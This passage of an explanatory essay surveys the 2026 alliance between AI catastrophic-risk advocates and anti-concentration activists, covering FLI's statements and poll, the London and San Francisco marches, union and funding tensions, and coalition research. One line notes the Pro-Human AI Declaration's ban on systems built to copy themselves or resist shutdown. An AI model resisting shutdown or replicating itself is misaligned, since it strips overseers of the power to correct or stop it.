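Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would rely much less on anybody's power to stop AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defense of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They want institutions reformed and call societal resilience the most neglected defense.

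Resilience means preparing for an attack or accident regardless of which model causes it. A hospital could keep backups that hackers can't access, and a health ministry could pay for factories able to make a new vaccine quickly. These measures work against open and foreign models, which American licensing can't reach, and they don't give an official the power to shut down AI. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that trying to keep dangerous AI in a few trusted hands would itself concentrate power.

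Resilience appeals to anti-concentration activists, but they see it as incomplete because the companies selling the defenses may be the same ones selling the AI. Catastrophic-risk advocates have a deeper objection, which is that backups and vaccines help against an enemy with human limits, and MIRI's staff don't expect a superintelligence to have them. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right about the pace of change, there will be time to reform institutions. Even if they are wrong, resilience would reduce the damage from the lesser disasters that both movements expect along the way, so it is worth paying for in either case.

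### Do the safeguards work?

Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from other industries, and the strongest concerns conflicts of interest. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants breaking the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, they assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

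The July version of FRONTIER bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. It also requires verifiers to disclose their funding and Congress's auditors to report every year on the verifiers' independence. But each developer would still hire its own verifier. Anthropic's rule that payment can't depend on results wouldn't solve this either, since a company could hire a friendlier evaluator the next year. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund would be better, but harder to arrange in AI, where the top tier would contain roughly five companies, by the count in *Congress moves at tech pace*, and few people have the skill to examine them.

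Public reporting has a decent record. American factories have had to publish their toxic chemical releases since the late 1980s, and the reported total fell by nearly half in about a decade, although some of the drop came from changes in how factories estimated them. Neighbors and journalists could compare one factory with another. AI companies' reports would need common measures to be comparable, and FRONTIER would let companies remove trade secrets and security details.

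Courts can stop a president, as the Supreme Court did in 1952 when it made Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War. That precedent would matter if a president tried to nationalize an AI company without Congress. The San Francisco ruling for Anthropic is a more recent example, though the Washington court's refusal shows that the outcome can depend heavily on which law the government uses. Judges who work in secret have been less of an obstacle. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance granted more than 99% of the government's requests in its first three decades, partly because officials revised weak ones before it ruled. An order against a frontier model would often rest on classified evidence, and a provisional order under the July bill could expire before a public court had finished hearing the case.

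## What holds the alliance together, and what strains it?

People in both movements sign the same documents and march together despite their disputes over pauses, open weights and inspections. They avoid conflict partly by leaving the hardest subjects out of what they sign. That doesn't work when someone has to pick the speakers for a rally or decide which candidate to fund.

### Two statements and their signers

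In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Catastrophic-risk advocates care most about the first condition. The second would let the public refuse even a system that scientists considered safe, which should appeal to anyone who objects that companies are building superintelligence without public permission. An accompanying paragraph of context lists economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties alongside extinction.

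The signers included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* also lists a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a papal adviser on AI. The statement leaves open who would enforce the ban, so both supporters and opponents of world treaties can sign it.

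To prepare its next document, FLI gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel in late January 2026, without telling them who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union officials and the progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's program on the future, called that "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests take over similar conferences. FLI had involved industry leaders in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles from its conference at Asilomar, California. Leaving the companies out also avoided one of the critics' main complaints about the Bletchley summit.

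*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out on March 4, with 33 principles under five headings. At least 94% of the attendees in New Orleans had approved each principle. This level of agreement is less remarkable because FLI had chosen the attendees and earlier workshops had already produced a draft.

The declaration includes demands from both movements. Catastrophic-risk advocates got the superintelligence ban again, almost word for word, along with off-switches and a rule against systems designed to copy themselves or resist shutdown. Anti-concentration activists got principles against bailouts and regulatory capture, and one headed "No AI Monopolies". Both got liability for developers, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

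The declaration's demands on catastrophic risk are more definite than its demands on concentrated power, though. It would prohibit superintelligence until its supporters met two conditions, but it says only that monopolies that concentrate power and stifle innovation "must be avoided". No principle mentions breaking up a company, separating cloud businesses from AI models or regulating prices, and data centers, chips, electricity and open weights don't appear at all. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, recalled that participants in New Orleans quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the published principle covers only weapons of mass destruction.

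By December, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed. The organizations include Encode and PauseAI from the catastrophic-risk movement, and Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Economic Security Project from the anti-concentration movement. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed. The total slightly overstates the coalition's strength. The April list, at the end of Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), includes a travel-guide website, a German network that studies extraterrestrial intelligence, and several names that appear twice.

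Some organizations signed with reservations. FLI first told reporters that the AFL-CIO had signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The Tech Institute endorsed the declaration's "spirit" and published its own supplement, in which it warned against accepting AI adoption as inevitable and asked people to recognize the technology's limits. The provisions that anti-concentration activists need most are those on liability and competition, which the Project Liberty Institute thought "will need elaboration".

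As of April, the list did not include the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Open Markets Institute or Food & Water Watch. The American Civil Liberties Union, the privacy group EPIC and the conservative Heritage Foundation were also missing, although Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which reproduces the January draft, names people from all three among the guests in New Orleans. Absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since some groups rarely sign other people's statements. AI Now and DAIR, which have spent years criticizing talk of extinction, plausibly do object. But Meredith Whittaker, the Signal president who has written papers with AI Now's leaders, did sign, so at least one of the 2023 critics has joined.

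The most surprising late signature is Mustafa Suleyman's, because he leads a Microsoft team working toward what he calls "humanist superintelligence". FLI excluded the companies from drafting the principles, but anyone can endorse them afterward, and endorsement carries no obligations.

### What the poll can and can't show

FLI also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The pollsters showed people pairs of opposing statements and asked which they agreed with more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording and the answers. In the table, statement A always agrees with the declaration.

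| Subject | Statement A | Statement B | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Monopolies and concentrated control | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Relationships and children | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Freedom and personal data | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| All of these together | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The wording probably helped. In the question on monopolies, statement A combines preventing monopolies, sharing the benefits widely, and letting the public guide big decisions. Statement B begins with the claim that the best AI will concentrate because it needs so much computing power, and then opposes "heavy antitrust or forced sharing". A voter who wants the benefits shared but distrusts antitrust law has no good answer. Most of the B statements read like lobbying, and the A statements mention no drawbacks.

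The combined statement in the last row of the table was more popular than any of its parts. If people had weighed every part, it should have been about as popular as the least popular one, because agreeing with all of it is harder than agreeing with some of it. People seem to have responded to the general tone, or to the part they liked best. They had also just answered five similar questions, which may have influenced their answers.

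FLI's summary stretches the results a bit further. According to its subtitle, "more than eight in ten" voters support oversight and want companies held accountable for harm, but exactly 80% chose the combined statement, and 72% chose statement A when the question was only about responsibility.

The pollsters tested the superintelligence ban differently, by asking whether people agreed with it. They found that 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were unsure. Only 45% agreed strongly, compared with 67% for keeping humanity in control of AI. The question also followed two others about human control, which may have raised support. Each movement's signature demand got 69%, the lowest support for anything in FLI's summary.

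At about the same time as FLI's poll, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens a much plainer question. 65% of them, and 53% of the Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So FLI was right that most Americans want more regulation, and roughly right about how many.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June and varied the alternatives in its questions. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data center with safeguards, 38% supported the ban and 47% preferred the data center. Voters chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful AI systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban over no rules at all by 63% to 17%.

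These numbers suggest that voters like what the two movements share better than what either wants most. Voters prefer regulation to a pause or a data center ban, but they would choose either of those over doing nothing. The poll also shows support for the allies' most successful joint campaign, against federal preemption, since only 16% of voters would stop states from regulating AI. It may also help interpret the November ballot measures, in which towns mostly had to accept or reject a data center and could not vote for one with national safeguards.

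### Marching together

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and a British group called Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. In its invitation, PauseAI called it the "first-ever coalition march" of AI activist groups. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier to campaign for citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI. About 300 people marched, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

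The march's official demand, stated in the press release from PauseAI (2026), was for chief executives to publicly support a pause, but the speakers covered much more. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers brought up data centers and water. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

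Some people left the protest unhappy, for opposite reasons. Understanding AI reported that Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that AI could kill everyone, complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" and thought the other side was not cooperating with him. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger sayyesdono said he heard "a lot of AI hype" and doomsday talk, which he considered the worst possible basis for a popular movement. He also thought it was futile to ask technology companies to behave morally.

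Two blog posts can't represent 300 people, but they show a problem that organizers can't solve by balancing the program, because any speech that pleases one of these men gives the other a reason to stay home. PauseAI's British chapter considered the march a coalition-building success and reported in *One year of PauseAI UK* that each group had brought about half the crowd.

Michaël Trazzi, who organized the San Francisco march three weeks later, avoided the problem by asking for less. He wanted each AI company to commit to pausing if all the others did, and he made agreement easier by leaving out the details of how a pause would work. He told Understanding AI that he had looked for a demand Anthropic's employees could support, and had not tried to hold the largest possible protest. About 200 people came, making it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier ones had drawn about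 25. Several speakers talked about chatbots and teenage suicide, but most of the people Understanding AI's reporter met were worried about an AI takeover.

By autumn the American coalition had grown much wider on the left. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organizations for the October 20 walkout, including Public Citizen, Food & Water Watch, National Nurses United, Trazzi's Stop the AI Race, and Evitable, founded by the AI safety researcher David Krueger. The street protest against the industry brought in at least one group, Food & Water Watch, that had not signed FLI's declaration of principles by April. In San Francisco the protesters rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters and also wanted Congress to act, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

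In London the two groups have since organized separately. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to its own rally on November 21 to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. On December 5, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people behind giant heads of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Jordan Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. They called it March Against the Machines, the name of the February march. Their invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers surveillance, stolen copyright, environmental damage and harm to marginalized people, but does not mention extinction. The march was open to any organization, and neither group has announced a split. PauseAI may have rallied separately because it had grown large enough to draw a crowd without help.

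### The labor left and Steve Bannon

Unions have joined some of these efforts, but warnings about extinction do little to win over many of their members. Bernie Sanders speaks of AI as a threat to human survival as well as to jobs, and the labor writer Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that this was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He said many in the labor movement see AI as the latest kind of automation and surveillance, which employers already use to cut jobs and watch workers. A union official who has spent years telling members that employers exaggerate what the software can do would find it awkward to ally with people who think it may soon outsmart humans. Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what AI policy the federation wants. Its members are split over data centers, which makes a clear answer harder.

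Max Tegmark of FLI has tried to connect the two fears. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, he defined superintelligence at the declaration's launch as something that can "replace every human job". That is a fair description, and a union can oppose mass replacement without believing that anyone will die. The definition is less useful for persuading people who think superintelligence is a sales pitch.

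Progressive signers also have to explain why they signed alongside Steve Bannon. He spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol, while Common Cause, another signer, has campaigned for clean elections since 1970. The disagreement also affects AI policy. Bannon wants mass deportations, and AI Now's main example of the state abusing AI is immigration enforcement. The walkout's partners included Schools Drop ICE, and Bannon's listeners seem unlikely to march beside that group. The declaration avoids this conflict because its principles about concentrated power almost all concern companies.

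Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave Nguyen a practical reason for accepting such company. Lawmakers can brush off a teachers' union that complains about chatbots, she argued, but they get nervous when churches, other unions and some conservatives make the same complaint. Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America could not foresee any political opposition to the declaration from left or right. He may be right about the principles, most of which are hard to oppose. But a progressive group could easily agree with all 33 and still refuse to help make Bannon respectable. His name may have deterred some signers, though nobody can count how many.

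### Whose candidates, and whose money?

The tension was clearest in the Democratic primary for North Carolina's fourth congressional district in March 2026. Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, who was challenging Representative Valerie Foushee. Foushee had the support of a super PAC (a political fund that can spend without limit if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate) led by Brad Carson, a former congressman and prominent AI safety advocate. Foushee won narrowly. People at the San Francisco march that same month celebrated having Sanders on their side.

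The result had as much to do with ordinary politics as with AI. Someone who wants a safety bill passed has good reason to please an incumbent who will probably vote on it. Sanders wants to replace moderates with progressives, whatever the incumbents think about AI. But Carson's political network had accepted $20 million from Anthropic a few weeks earlier, which gave the left an uglier explanation, that an AI company had helped defeat Sanders's candidate. San Francisco had a similar contest, though company money was not central to it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

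Both movements face a much richer opponent, Leading the Future. According to Brookings, its $140 million reportedly included $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Employees of AI companies have set up a rival, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations.

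Some of the money behind the movements themselves also comes from technology. The table shows the main ties that make people suspicious.

| Donor | Source of the money | What the donor has supported |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, which he helped to build | FLI, which he co-founded. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Facebook, which he co-founded | The largest foundation funding AI safety, whose grantees include the Center for AI Safety. He was also an early investor in Anthropic |
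| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum, a cryptocurrency he co-founded | FLI, through a gift of cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021 |
| Chris Hughes | Facebook, which he co-founded | The Economic Security Project, which he co-founded |
| Pierre Omidyar | eBay, which he founded | Groups that campaign for competition and accountability in technology, through the Omidyar Network |

Anti-concentration activists also take money from technology fortunes, but eBay doesn't build frontier AI, and Hughes left Facebook in 2007, long before the company began building it. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic itself. FLI's position is hard to explain as an effort to protect Tallinn's investment, because a 15-year moratorium on superintelligence would badly hurt the value of Anthropic's shares. It is more reasonable to suspect Carson's network of serving its funder's interests, since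 Anthropic funds it directly and it promotes the kind of regulation Anthropic says it wants.

This problem may grow. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and their shares have had a market price since the company went public in November. Many of its employees also care about AI safety. If even a small part of that money goes to catastrophic-risk groups, they will be much better funded than their allies, and their funding will depend on the value of a company they are supposed to restrain. The groups could reduce the suspicion by refusing the gifts or by accepting them only through a fund that Anthropic's people don't control, though few small organizations want to turn down money.

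Activists can distrust AI companies and still believe that AI is dangerous. When dozens of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that there was little time left to prepare for AI cyberattacks, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called their hypocrisy "equal parts staggering and disgusting". He argued, in Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, that a threat serious enough to need urgent government help is serious enough to justify binding rules for the companies that created it. Most catastrophic-risk advocates would agree, so the two movements can make this argument together.

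### Is this the kind of coalition that lasts?

In *Social movement coalitions* (2017), Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos reviewed the research on coalitions and found five factors that help them form: ties between individuals, suitable organizations, compatible beliefs and identities, the political environment, and resources. They also examined how far these factors affect whether coalitions survive. The AI alliance has plenty of some of these factors and is short of others.

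The political environment does the most to hold the alliance together. Van Dyke studied more than 2,600 left-wing protests on American campuses between 1930 and 1990 and found that groups from different movements were more likely to join forces when a threat affected many kinds of people at once. Federal preemption was such a threat because it would have abolished both safety laws and hiring laws. An administration that favors the industry and a super PAC that attacks the industry's critics also encourage the two groups to work together.

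Van Dyke's campus study also found that organizations with several causes made it easier for movements to work together. Public Citizen is the best example. It fought the OpenAI restructuring and preemption, signed the declaration, supported the walkout and joined the November lawsuit. Encode plays a similar role from the catastrophic-risk side. Groups devoted to one demand, such as PauseAI, find it harder to give their allies' causes equal time.

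Research on academic co-authorship shows that safety and ethics researchers work together little, and the political alliance likewise relies on a small set of people who keep turning up. FLI has hired some of them to broaden the alliance, including a labor organizer and a moral theologian who works with churches. Demand Progress, a progressive group, sent an adviser to New Orleans whose biography on the event's website calls the tension between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides".

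Compatible beliefs are the weakest of the five. The two movements agree that a few executives shouldn't decide the future of AI, but they disagree about whether the technology is as powerful as those executives claim. That affects almost everything else, from what to say at a rally to how much to worry about growth in computing power. The disagreement could narrow as AI systems improve, since a union official whose members are losing work to AI has less reason to call it hype. But better AI could also make the movements' priorities diverge, if one responds by demanding a halt and the other by demanding a share of the profits.

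Resources can either hold the alliance together or strain it. In the campus study, wealthier organizations mostly formed coalitions within their own movement. The same pattern may apply in London, where PauseAI needed Pull the Plug more when it could attract a few dozen people than when it could attract a thousand.

In *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986), Suzanne Staggenborg followed six coalitions and found that they tended to form at moments of unusual threat or opportunity. Afterward, ideological quarrels and each group's need to look after itself pulled them apart. Coalitions with outside money coped better because they weren't competing with their members for funds. The two AI movements already avoid some of that competition because they rely on mostly different donors. But their alliance has no shared staff or budget and no agreed way to settle disputes, so the groups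 have to rebuild it for each campaign. If Congress offered one movement its main demand at the other's expense, the two would have no meeting or committee in which to decide together how to respond.
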